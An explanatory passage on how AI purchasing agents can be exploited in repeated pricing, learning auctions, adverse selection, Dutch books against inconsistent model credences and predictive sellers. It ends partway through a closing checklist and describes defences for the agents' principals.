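The result also holds when buyers' values are spread evenly instead of falling into two types. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas (2005) work out this case in *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition*, a survey of this research. If values run from 0 to 100 and the second period again counts half as much as the first, the seller opens at about 42, then charges returning customers 56 and everyone else 28. It earns a total of 34.7 per potential buyer, compared with 37.5 for a seller that cannot recognise its customers and charges 50 throughout. Buyers' average surplus is 22.9,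 compared with 18.8 when the seller cannot recognise them.

Patience matters more in longer relationships. The high-value renter gives up at most 100 − 60 = 40 by refusing one offer. If the seller then mistakes the renter for a low-value one, the renter gains 40 in every later period. If each period's gains count for a fraction δ of the previous period's, those later gains are worth 40 × δ/(1 − δ) now, which is more than 40 whenever δ is above one half. Fudenberg and Villas-Boas report that Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, found that with renters this patient the seller ends up charging 60 throughout when the number of periods is very large.

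An agent that buys computing time every minute has a discount factor δ very close to 1, so it is in a strong position if it will deal with the same seller for a long time. This assumes that the seller can recognise the buyer and thinks the buyer might really place a low value on computing time.

### Sellers that learn from refusals

Real sellers and buyers seldom calculate such equilibria. Many use a learning rule, which tries different prices or bids and shifts towards those that have paid off. Researchers judge these rules by their regret:

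regret = what the best single action would have earned over all rounds − what the learner earned.

A rule is "no-regret" if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other side does. This guarantee protects less against exploitation than it seems to, because it takes the other side's behaviour as given, when a different action might have changed that behaviour.

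A seller can have no regret and still earn very little. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) explains that a buyer that refuses every price above a few cents will teach a no-regret seller to charge a few cents. The seller has no regret because this buyer would have refused any higher price. The paper therefore proposes a stricter measure, *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a buyer that accepted every price below its value.

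One of their pricing rules starts at the highest possible value, lowers the price by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and keeps it the same after each purchase. Suppose the price starts at 100 and falls by about 1 percent per refusal, which is the setting they recommend for 10,000 rounds. A buyer with a value of 80, who knows the rule, should wait until

price ≤ 80 × (1 − γ) / (1 − 0.99γ),

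where γ is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps when it comes one round later. If γ is 0.9, the buyer starts to buy at about 73. If γ is 0.99, it refuses about 90 offers and then pays about 40 from then on.

Amin and colleagues prove that a seller can learn to charge the right price only if the buyer cares much less about the future than the seller does. Their example is an advertiser that loses most of the value by waiting, because it wants to reach people who have just looked at its products. *Privacy Can Arise Endogenously in an Economic System with Learning Agents* (2024) shows that a seller can meet the no-regret standard by price-discriminating in every round and still earn less than it could.

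Refusals have this effect only if the seller sets the buyer's price from that buyer's own record. If the seller learns from thousands of other customers, one agent's refusals hardly change the price, so the agent might as well accept any price below what the item is worth to it.

### Sellers that exploit a learning buyer

Learning rules can also hurt buyers, and many buyers appear to use them. One study found that advertisers on Microsoft's Bing behaved in a way largely consistent with no-regret learning. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) examines how much a seller can earn from such a buyer.

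In their main example, rescaled here, a single buyer bids for one item in every round. The item's value to the buyer changes at random each round and is 25 half the time, 50 a quarter of the time and 100 a quarter of the time, for an average of 50. A seller that posts a fixed price of 25, 50 or 100 earns 25 per round on average, and no other fixed price earns more.

Suppose instead that the seller accepts only bids of 0, which never win, and 100, which always win. For the first 300 of 600 rounds, it gives the buyer the item for free if the buyer bids 100. For the last 300, it charges 100. The buyer keeps a running total of what each bid has earned at each value, and picks the bid with the best total for its current value.

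- When its value is 100, it bids 100 throughout, because it never pays more than the item is worth.
- When its value is 50, it gains 50 each time in the first half and loses 50 each time in the second. The total stays positive until the end, so it keeps bidding.
- When its value is 25, it gains 25 each time in the first half and then loses 75 each time. The total reaches zero around round 400, and it stops.

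The seller makes 100 sales at a price of 100 between rounds 301 and 400, then sells in about half of the last 200 rounds. It earns 20,000, compared with 15,000 from a fixed price. Braverman and colleagues prove that if the seller adds more bids and switches each from free to expensive at its own time, it can take nearly all of the 30,000 the items are worth to the buyer.

With a value of 50, the buyer breaks even and has no regret in the technical sense, because neither bid would have done better if used in every round. But if it had stopped at round 400, as it did when its value was 25, it would have kept two thirds of its early gains.

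The rules that fail in this way are *mean-based*, meaning they almost never choose an action whose total payoff so far is well behind the best. Most standard rules are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which favours actions according to how well they would have done so far. A mean-based buyer responds too slowly to a price change because the good early rounds still count in each action's total. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to auctions with several such buyers, where the seller doesn't need to know exactly which rule the buyers use.

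Banning bids above the item's value helps but does not solve the problem. In the example, the seller can then start with a minimum price of 50 and drop it to 25 after a third of the rounds. A buyer with a value of 100 keeps bidding 50 to the end, because that bid has the higher total payoff so far. The seller earns 29.2 per round, more than the 25 from a fixed price.

### Learning rules that resist manipulation

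A better rule also compares the buyer's results with what it would have earned by bidding as if its value were lower. Braverman and colleagues build one by giving an ordinary learning rule some extra options, such as "bid what I would bid if my value were 25". In the example, the buyer with a value of 50 would learn to use that option and stop overpaying.

This works because a buyer that gains nothing by acting as if it had another value is in the same position as a buyer in an auction where honest bidding is best. With one buyer, the most a seller can earn from such an auction is the revenue from the best fixed price. A seller facing this rule can therefore earn at most 25 per round, plus an amount that becomes negligible over many rounds.

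*From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (Zhao, 2026) gives a simpler way to get this protection. The agent learns one bidding plan for all its possible values instead of learning separately for each one. The plan divides the values into consecutive bands, with a higher bid for each higher band, and the learning rule adjusts how much of the probability falls in each band. After every round, the rule receives an estimate of how a small change in each band would have affected the buyer's surplus.

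Zhao proves that any no-regret rule used in this way, including multiplicative weights, resists manipulation. If every bidder does this, the seller's average revenue can exceed that of the best single auction by at most an amount that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds reduces this limit to a tenth. This holds even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of zero costs nothing.

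The guarantee covers auctions of a single item where each bidder's values come independently from a fixed distribution that the bidder knows. It does not cover haggling over several terms. For games in general, Zhao cites earlier proofs that an agent must minimise *swap regret* to be safe from manipulation. Swap regret is how much better the agent could have done by consistently replacing one of its actions with another, such as bidding 25 every time it bid 50. A principal whose agent bids in repeated auctions should ask which of these guarantees the agent's learning rule has, since being "no-regret" alone guarantees little.

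### Simulating a regular opponent

Language models don't reliably learn from repeated negotiation by themselves. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* had pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash models negotiate over the same kind of item 20 times, with the full history in view. In most pairings, the results were about the same at the end as at the beginning.

The paper's method adds a second model that reads the past negotiations, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent in simulations. Before each message, the agent drafts five strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation under each, and sends the message that led to the best simulated result. When the second model's prediction of the opponent's response is uncertain, it assumes the response that is best for the agent, which encourages the agent to try ambitious offers.

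In the main tests, the item cost the seller 43 and the buyer's budget was 63. Agents with the simulator improved over the series and did better than agents that reasoned for longer. The method also helped Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 as buyers and as sellers, although Claude gained the least in both roles. Current models are much more capable than these and may learn better without the simulator.

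The advantage persisted when the opponent's limit changed before every negotiation. The simulator had learned how the opponent bargained, so an agent cannot protect itself just by having a different limit each time. It would also have to vary its habits, such as how fast it concedes.

An agent that uses such a simulator may itself be exploitable. The method is based on *smooth fictitious play*, in which a player responds to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. This is equivalent to follow-the-perturbed-leader, one of the mean-based rules that a seller can exploit. A patient counterparty might therefore exploit the agent by being generous for many rounds and then becoming much tougher. The paper reports no test against such an opponent, and a language model that reads the whole history may detect the change sooner than the formula would.

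Being modelled is not always bad for an agent. In a second game, where both sides could gain by trading goods they valued differently, the combined gains were highest when both used the simulator.

### Learning about one buyer from another

A seller can learn about a buyer it has never met from other buyers linked to that buyer. *Learning From Social Interactions* (Lin, Duan and Huang, 2024) models two friends who each place either a high or a low value on a product, with equal probability. Friends with the same value like to discuss the product online, while those with different values avoid the subject. The seller sees whether they talk, then sells to one after the other.

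Suppose the two possible values are 100 and 50. Without the social data, the seller can do no better than ask both friends for 100, which earns 100 on average from the pair. With the data, the seller asks the first friend for 100 and learns that friend's value from the answer. The second friend has the same value if the two talk often, and the other value if they don't. The seller can then charge the second friend exactly that value, which is 75 on average, so the total rises to 125. This 25 percent gain is the largest possible with two buyers. In a network of ten linked buyers who don't know the seller does this, the gain can reach 45 percent.

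Buyers who know they are being tracked can hide the link between them by talking less, but this gives them little protection. It lowers the seller's revenue by at most 8.3 percent compared with secret tracking. It can even leave the buyers worse off, because both friends may give up the conversation when only one of them needed to do so to hide the link.

The model is simplified, since real friends' values do not match so neatly, but AI agents may be linked more closely than friends are. Two purchasing agents for the same company may have similar budgets and identical instructions, so a seller that recognises the connection can test prices on one and use the results on the other. The company should coordinate their refusals, or at least keep one agent from accepting a price that the other is trying to bring down.

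### What each defence costs

**Fresh identities.** An agent can open a new account for each purchase so that the seller cannot connect them. In the rental example, a single high-value buyer doing this would rent at 80, return as a stranger and pay 60, for a surplus of 40 instead of 20. But if all buyers did it, the seller could no longer use their histories and would charge 100 in both periods, so high-value buyers would lose the 20 they gain when the seller recognises them. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a set of lecture notes by Liang, gives the general result that a seller renting to anonymous buyers earns as much as one that can commit to its prices.

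An agent that takes a fresh identity loses its reputation and any credit or discount that a supplier gives to customers with a record of paying on time. It also loses any reputation for refusing high prices, which a patient buyer needs to get a low price. Fresh identities therefore suit occasional purchases from sellers that offer nothing for loyalty. They fail if the payment details, delivery address or style of bargaining reveal who the buyer is, and some marketplaces forbid them.

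**A separate agent for each deal.** A principal can keep its account but start a new agent for every negotiation, with no memory of earlier deals, so that the agent cannot reveal what the principal paid last time. However, the seller still has its own records, so the new agent may know less about the relationship than the seller does. For example, it will not know that this seller always lowers its price after a second refusal. The principal can partly fill this gap by giving each new agent a short briefing about the seller that leaves out the principal's own limits. The seller can still notice bargaining habits that come from the model and instructions the agents share.

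**Long contracts.** If the two sides fix the price for the whole relationship at the start, the buyer can accept without worrying that the next price will be higher, but the seller can charge for this security. In the two-period rental, a high-value buyer would pay up to 130, in first-period money, for a contract covering both periods. This equals paying 80 and then 100, so at that price the buyer gains nothing from the contract.

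Over a very long relationship, a long contract can make the buyer worse off. With δ at 0.9, Fudenberg and Villas-Boas' formula implies that a high-value buyer would accept a contract at 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64 per period, but a seller limited to short contracts would end up charging 60. The buyer also gives up the chance to switch if its needs change or a cheaper rival appears. A long contract is most useful to a buyer that cannot go without the item while it waits for a lower price.

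**Planned refusals.** The principal can tell the agent in advance to turn down some profitable offers. How many depends on how likely the seller is to lower its price. Let s be the probability that it will come down to a price p_low after a refusal, and suppose that the buyer will otherwise gain nothing in the second period. A buyer with value v should refuse a first price p if

v − p < δ × s × (v − p_low).

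In the rental example, the buyer should refuse any price above 80 if the seller is sure to come down, but only prices above 90 if the chance of that is one half. Refusing leaves the buyer without the machine for one period, and perhaps a second if the seller holds firm. The agent should therefore plan refusals for items the principal can do without for a while, and for sellers it expects to meet often. It should also record how each seller responds, to correct its estimate of s.

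**Memory limits.** An agent that learns from experience might discard old results so that early low prices stop influencing its bids. This helps against a seller that gives items away for 300 rounds and then charges 100. If the agent values each item at 50 and remembers only the last 60 rounds, it will stop bidding after about 30 expensive rounds. But a seller that discovers this can give the item away for 31 rounds, charge 100 for 29, and repeat. The agent makes a small gain over every 60 rounds, so it keeps bidding and ends up with almost no surplus. It also forgets useful facts about prices that change slowly. Where one of the manipulation-resistant rules applies, it is a better remedy.

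A principal can instead ask the seller for a contract that forbids it to use past purchases in setting prices. Whether this helps depends on the buyers. When 70 percent of renters have the high value and are far-sighted, the ban raises the seller's earnings from 100 to 105 and costs each high-value buyer 20. When 55 percent have the high value and are short-sighted, the ban lowers the opening price from 100 to 60.

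## Trading when the other side may know more or predict the agent's choice

An agent can hide its limit, refuse high prices and still lose money, because the seller may know something about the goods that the agent doesn't. Suppose a server is worth 100 to the agent if it is sound and 20 if it is faulty, and three in four are sound, so the average value is 80. Each seller knows whether its own server is sound, and won't sell a sound one for less than 70. If the agent offers 65, only the sellers of faulty servers will accept, and the agent will lose 45 on each purchase, even though 65 is well below the average value. If it offers 75, every seller will accept, and the agent will gain 5 on average.

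Better-informed parties tend to propose or accept trades that are bad for the other side, which economists call adverse selection. An agent should therefore treat every offer, and every acceptance of its own offers, as evidence about the goods. A low price ceiling works well when sellers differ only in their costs, but when the owners of better goods also demand higher prices, it leaves the agent with the worst goods.

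### A company that no bid can buy

Samuelson and Bazerman (1985) devised an extreme case in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations*. A buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it bid for a company. The company is worth v to its owner, who knows v, and 1.5v to the buyer, who could run it better. The buyer knows only that v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100.

Since the company is worth 50 to its owner on average and 75 to the buyer, a bid of 60 seems to leave room for both to gain. But the owner accepts 60 only if v is below 60. Companies in that range are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses 15. For any bid b up to 100,

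average gain if the owner accepts = 1.5 × b/2 − b = −b/4.

When a positive bid succeeds, the buyer loses a quarter of the bid on average. The buyer should therefore bid nothing, even though every possible sale would create value.

A little information can make the trade profitable for the buyer. Suppose an audit shows whether v is above 50. If it is, the buyer can bid 100, and the owner will accept. These companies are worth an average of 112.5 to the buyer, so it gains an average of 12.5. If v is below 50, the buyer should still not bid.

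The two sides can also make the price depend on the facts. If they set it at 1.2 times the value v that an auditor establishes after the sale, the owner gains 0.2v and the buyer 0.3v, whatever v turns out to be. A refund for faulty servers works the same way in a smaller deal. An agent that suspects adverse selection should ask for an inspection or a refund before it haggles over the price, because bidding less for the company reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

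### Bets that both sides want

The company's buyer and owner at least had something to gain from a sale. A pure bet creates nothing, so one side can profit only at the other's expense. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions private information can never give people a reason to trade. Their no-trade theorem assumes that:

- before the information arrived, no trade could have made anyone better off without hurting someone else;
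- nobody likes risk for its own sake;
- the parties agree about how to interpret the evidence, even if they began with different opinions;
- it is common knowledge that the trade is possible and that everybody accepts it, meaning that each party knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Any trade they agree on then leaves every party exactly as well off as no trade would. If they all dislike risk, they don't trade.

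Milgrom and Stokey give an example of a bet, retold here with a server. Agent A would bet a dollar that the server is sound, and Agent B would bet a dollar that it is faulty. A test has five possible results, and the table gives the probability of each combination of server condition and test result.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 | Result 4 | Result 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server sound | 20% | 5% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
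| Server faulty | 5% | 15% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

Each agent learns only which of its groups contains the result. A's groups are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}, and B's are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}. Suppose the result is 3. A knows that it is 3 or 4, so A assigns probability 2/3 to the server being sound. B knows that it is 2 or 3, so B assigns probability 2/3 to the server being faulty. If each relies only on its own information, both take the bet.

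Before betting, A could consider when B would accept. B's own information favours "faulty" after result 3 and also, with probability 5/9, after result 4. A therefore seems to learn nothing from B's acceptance, and A still bets.

A also has to consider what B would infer from A's acceptance. If B knows that the result is 4 or 5, it can work out that A would refuse after 5. The bet would then take effect only after result 4, when the server is sound three times in four, so B should refuse. A can therefore work out that B will accept only if the result is 3, when the server is equally likely to be sound or faulty. Neither agent then expects to gain, and any dislike of risk is enough to prevent the bet.

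Real markets break all of these assumptions to some degree. Most often, the parties have practical reasons to trade, as when the buyer has work for the server and the seller is closing an office. Traders also disagree about what evidence means, and some reason only from their own information. The blog post *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, which leaves out how prices form.

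An agent can still use the theorem to examine an offer by asking which of the theorem's assumptions fails. If the seller really is closing an office, the trade can benefit both sides. If the agent can't find a practical reason for the other side to trade, the failed assumption may be the one about the agent's own reasoning.

### Quoting prices to traders who may know the answer

Some agents have to name prices before they know who will respond. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, worked out how a dealer should set such prices. Suppose an agent deals in a contract that pays 1 if some event happens, and the agent's credence in the event is 0.6. One trader in five knows whether the event will happen, and buys or sells accordingly. The others are equally likely to buy or sell, for reasons of their own.

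If the event is going to happen, the buyers are the informed fifth of traders plus half of the rest, or 60 percent of everybody. If it isn't, only 40 percent of traders buy. By Bayes' rule, the agent's credence should change as follows:

after someone buys: (0.6 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.36 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69

after someone sells: (0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.50

These are also the break-even prices. The agent should sell the contract at about 0.69 and buy it at 0.50. At those prices, it loses to the informed traders and recovers the loss from the other traders.

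An agent that buys and sells at 0.6 breaks even on average with uninformed traders. Informed traders buy only when the event will happen, which costs the agent 0.4, and sell only when it won't, which costs the agent 0.6. The agent's average loss to an informed trader is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. If one fifth of traders are informed, that is 0.096 per trader overall.

| Share of traders who know the answer | Agent's break-even buying price | Agent's break-even selling price | Average loss per trade if it deals both ways at 0.6 |
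|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.024 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.096 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The agent also has to change its quotes after every trade. After someone buys at 0.69, the agent's credence is 0.69, and its next break-even prices are 0.60 and 0.77. If it keeps the old quotes, an informed trader can come back under another name and buy again at 0.69.

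The agent's job is harder in practice than in the model. The model's uninformed traders never leave, but real ones go elsewhere when the gap between the prices gets too wide. Their departure raises the share of informed traders, so the agent has to widen the gap again, and trade may stop altogether. The agent also has to estimate the informed share, and its own records can help. If contracts it sold at 0.69 pay out 80 percent of the time, it faces more informed traders than it thought, or its credences are too low.

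### Bets offered only where the agent is wrong

These quotes protect the agent only if its starting credence is about right. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) warns forecasters against posting their best estimates as odds. Imperfect estimates put at least one outcome's probability too low, and a better-informed client will bet on that outcome.

Large pricing errors cost an agent disproportionately more than small ones. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) models gamblers who buy more contracts the further their own probability lies above the asking price. Suppose a gambler knows the true probability and buys 10 contracts for each 0.1 by which it exceeds the agent's price. If the price is 0.1 too low, the agent loses 0.1 on each of 10 contracts, or 1 in total. If it is 0.2 too low, the agent loses 0.2 on each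 of 20, or 4 in total. An agent should therefore limit how much it will trade at any one quoted price.

A counterparty that knows the agent's error will propose only the bets that the error makes profitable. Suppose the agent's credence that a server is sound is 0.75 when it should be 0.5. The counterparty will offer to sell contracts that pay 1 if the server is sound at 0.70, but it will never offer to buy them. The agent can test for this by asking the counterparty for a buying price. A counterparty that sells at 0.70 and would also buy at 0.66 is less likely to know that the contract is worth only 0.50, because it would then expect to lose 0.16 on each contract it bought. If the counterparty will trade in only one direction, the agent should check its credence before going on.

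### Sure losses from inconsistent credences

An agent can also lose to a counterparty that knows nothing about the goods. Suppose a server is worth 100 if sound and 20 if faulty, and a purchasing agent buys it for 80 because it thinks the server has a 0.75 probability of being sound. The seller then asks the agent, or another copy of it, a differently worded question about hidden defects, and this time the answer implies a 0.40 probability that the server is faulty, rather than 0.25. The seller uses that answer to sell it a warranty for 0.40 × 80 = 32, which pays 80 if the server is faulty. The principal has now paid 112 for a server and warranty that are together worth 100 whether or not the server is sound.

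A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that such a set exists whenever the prices at which someone will bet break the laws of probability. If the prices obey those laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. In *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, the bettor who constructs the Dutch book knows the agent's odds but has no information about the world that the agent lacks. Consistency therefore protects an agent from clever counterparties but does little to protect it from well-informed ones. For example, an agent that is certain every server is sound has perfectly consistent credences but will still buy many faulty servers.

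Language models often give inconsistent probabilities. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models logically related questions about future events in separate queries and applied ten checks to the answers. One check was whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 1, and another was whether a reworded question got the same answer. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as exploitable as giving 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the checks of each of these two types.

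Paleka and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a program that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they were consistent. This worked for the type of check it targeted, but it didn't reliably improve the answers on other types or make the forecasts more accurate.

More recent models have the same weakness, to very different degrees. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, for the probabilities of 14 overlapping events on the next day. A program then calculated the largest profit per dollar of total stakes that someone betting against the answers could guarantee. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to the two halves of a range, but 0.8167 to the whole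 range. The halves add up to 0.7833, so a bettor could buy bets on both halves, sell a bet on the whole range, and guarantee a profit of about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

The average guaranteed profit against the most consistent model, GPT-OSS-120B, was 0.2 cents per dollar, compared with 20 cents against the least consistent, Mistral Small 3.2. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but accuracy varied much less between models. No money changed hands and the figures cover only stock returns, so they don't measure what a counterparty would earn in other markets.

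In further tests on GPT-OSS-120B, adding certain irrelevant remarks to the question multiplied the guaranteed profit by ten or more. Two remarks had the largest effects. One expressed optimism about the stock, and in the other, someone who said they knew little about forecasting gave a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent also raised the profit significantly. A counterparty can easily slip such remarks into a conversation. Averaging five answers to the same question helped only a little, because the model gave the same answer all five times in 95 percent of cases.

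Asking for all 14 probabilities in one query did help, reducing the profit almost to the level that rounding would produce. A principal with many copies of an agent can apply this result by having one process estimate all the related probabilities together, away from any counterparty, and store them in a table that every copy reads. When new evidence arrives, that process should revise the whole table.

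An agent can further protect itself by setting its selling prices above its buying prices. Andrews and Sarkar prove that a counterparty's guaranteed profit equals the smallest margin within which all of the model's probabilities can be adjusted to make them consistent with each other. If that margin is 0.01, an agent that adds 0.01 to every selling price and subtracts 0.01 from every buying price cannot suffer a sure loss on those bets. A model as inconsistent as Mistral Small 3.2 would need to adjust its prices by about 0.20 in each direction, so few counterparties would trade with it.

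### Prices that differ from beliefs

The dealer with a credence of 0.6 was right to sell at 0.69 and buy at 0.50. This is awkward for a long philosophical tradition that equates a person's degree of belief with the price at which they would take either side of a bet. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) examine one difficulty with this view, that the opportunity to bet may itself affect how likely the event seems. If a stranger offers to bet that your server will fail tonight, you have some reason to think it will.

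*When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1990) shows that prices and beliefs can differ even when the opponent has no special knowledge, because a prize may be worth more in some outcomes than in others. Suppose an agent thinks a currency has an even chance of losing half its value. A bet that pays 1 unit of that currency if it falls is worth only 0.25 on average in today's money, because the prize is worth half as much whenever the agent wins. If the agent also pays for the bet at the end, in the same currency, a fair price is about 0.33, although the agent's credence that the currency will fall is 0.5.

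An agent should store its credences separately from its prices and derive the prices from them, taking into account who may respond. A better-informed counterparty could see from published credences which side to take. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who is free to decline bets can avoid a sure loss by declining, whatever their credences. A dealer that has promised to quote prices at all times gives up this protection, so it needs consistent credences more than an occasional buyer does.

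### A seller who predicts the choice

In all these cases, the facts were fixed and the counterparty knew more about them or about the agent's credences. A seller that can predict the agent's choice may instead arrange the facts to make that choice a bad one. Aumann and Dreze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, argue that the standard way of constructing subjective probabilities doesn't apply to an adversary's choices.

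Suppose a seller lists two servers at 55 each. One works and is worth 100 to the buyer, and the other is faulty and worth 20. The seller runs a copy of the buyer's agent and puts the faulty server behind the listing that the copy prefers. If the copy predicts the real agent's choice 75 percent of the time, the agent gets the working server only 25 percent of the time. Its purchase is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 on average, so it loses 15 on average. An agent that assumes each listing is equally likely to have the working server will value each at 60 and buy one.

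In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study a simpler problem of this kind, called the Adversarial Offer. A buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that it predicted the buyer would not buy.

| Seller's prediction | Contents of box 1 | Contents of box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer will buy box 1 | 0 | 3 |
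| The buyer will buy box 2 | 3 | 0 |
| The buyer will buy neither | 3 | 3 |

Both sides know that the prediction is right 75 percent of the time. Whichever box the buyer chooses therefore has only a 0.25 probability of containing 3. The buyer's average result is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25, so it would do better to walk away.

Causal decision theory, which many philosophers accept, nevertheless recommends buying. It rates options by their effects, and buying a box cannot change what is in it because the seller has already filled the boxes. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities, before it decides, that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more. On this calculation, that box is worth at least 1.5 and costs 1, so the buyer expects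 to gain at least 0.5.

As soon as it has paid, the buyer can see that its choice is evidence about the prediction and regrets the purchase. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, takes this evidence into account before the choice. It rates an option by the average outcome for those who choose it, and recommends buying nothing.

The seller can profit with only a small predictive advantage. If it predicts correctly 55 percent of the time, it can put 2.10 in a box instead of 3. The causal buyer values the better-looking box at 1.05 or more and pays 1 for it, but that box contains only 0.45 × 2.10 = 0.945 on average.

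Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer's loss is certain, not just an average. On Monday, after making its prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for a fee of 0.20. A buyer that uses causal decision theory foresees that it will buy a box on Tuesday and lose 0.25 on average, so it pays the fee. It therefore loses 0.20 for certain, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

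The Adversarial Offer differs from Newcomb's problem, the best-known case against causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects a person to leave a second box that visibly contains $1,000. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, so its followers usually don't get the million. Its defenders reply that the predictor gave those followers worse options. That reply is weaker in the Adversarial Offer, because the buyer could have declined to buy and lost nothing.

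### Can the buyer escape by being unpredictable?

Defenders of causal decision theory could respond that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller cannot predict the coin and has filled one box, the buyer finds money half the time and gains 0.5 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that causal decision theory allows a coin toss only when the two boxes look equally good, and even then does not require one. A seller can break the tie by always adding a cent to box 1. A seller that can see whether the buyer is randomising could also leave both boxes empty whenever the buyer does so, and then a causal buyer would never toss a coin.

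An agent that follows causal decision theory also won't pay for randomness. In Arif Ahmed's story *Dicing with Death*, a traveller must be in Aleppo or Damascus tomorrow, and Death waits in whichever city he predicts the traveller will choose. A merchant sells the use of a coin that even Death cannot predict. If survival is worth 10, using the coin is worth 5 minus the merchant's fee. By causal reasoning, the values of the two cities add up to 10, so at least one is worth 5 or more, and buying the coin is never the best choice. Lu defends the theory in *On Dicing with Death*, arguing that the story needs an explanation of how Death can predict everything except the coin, and that the case for buying the coin is much less obvious once that explanation is given.

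Other replies change how the buyer deliberates. One proposal requires a choice to remain best after the buyer learns that it will make that choice. None of the three options passes this test. A buyer about to choose box 1 should expect the money to be in box 2, and vice versa. A buyer about to walk away should expect both boxes to be full. Only an even gamble between the boxes passes, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a seller could leave both boxes empty whenever it predicts a gamble.

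In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz objects that their argument bases the value of each box on what the buyer believed before deliberating. In Schwarz's preferred version of causal decision theory, a choice has to look best at the moment of choosing, so buying a box is never the right decision. The buyer should stay undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than by walking away. If the seller can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz suggests that walking away then seems better than buying, though the rules of rational choice may not settle the matter.

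This disagreement matters less for software than it might seem, because the outcome depends on how the program chooses when it is undecided. If it always picks the first of two listings that look equally good, a seller with a copy of the program will find that out. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same point about any deterministic program whose code the seller knows. Language models randomise poorly by themselves, so separate code should make the random choice. The seller usually cannot see whether the agent has randomised.

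Oesterheld and Conitzer consider two further repairs that are useful in practice. A buyer could use several sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is, and judge each purchase by whichever set gives it the lowest expected value. It would then refuse to buy either box. Similarly, the dealer who buys at 0.50 and sells at 0.69 refuses to trade either way at 0.60.

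The other fix is to choose a policy for the whole situation in advance. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this avoids the cancellation fee but doesn't by itself prevent the loss in the one-step offer, where the seller has already made its prediction. A principal, however, can usually set the agent's policy before any seller starts predicting the agent's choices. The policy then affects the prediction, so under both causal and evidential reasoning the principal should choose an agent that refuses offers whose contents depend on a forecast of its choice. The principal could allow an exception when the agent can randomise without the seller seeing the result and the seller cannot make every option bad.

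### Questions to ask before accepting

An agent can check for these dangers by asking four questions. The answers are usually obvious for a mass-produced item at a public price. The check deserves more effort when the item is unusual, the stakes are large or the offer was unsolicited.

1. **Why is this offered?** The agent should look for something the counterparty gains other than the agent's mistake, such as cash it needs or stock it cannot use. A stated motive counts for little unless the agent can check it. If no motive turns up, the agent can ask for an inspection, a refund clause or a price for the opposite trade.

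2. **Why to me?** A seller may have approached many agents and chosen the one that overvalues the goods most. If ten agents make independent errors spread evenly between −10 and 10, the highest estimate is about 8 too high on average. The agent should subtract this before comparing its estimate with the price. It should also find out whether the seller could have arranged the goods after rehearsing against a copy. One defence is to have the seller fix the contents of every lot first, and then let a random number choose between lots that look equally good.

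3. **Why now?** The counterparty may have seen news that the agent hasn't. The agent should put an expiry time on its own quotes, and refresh its information before it accepts anything that has suddenly become attractive.

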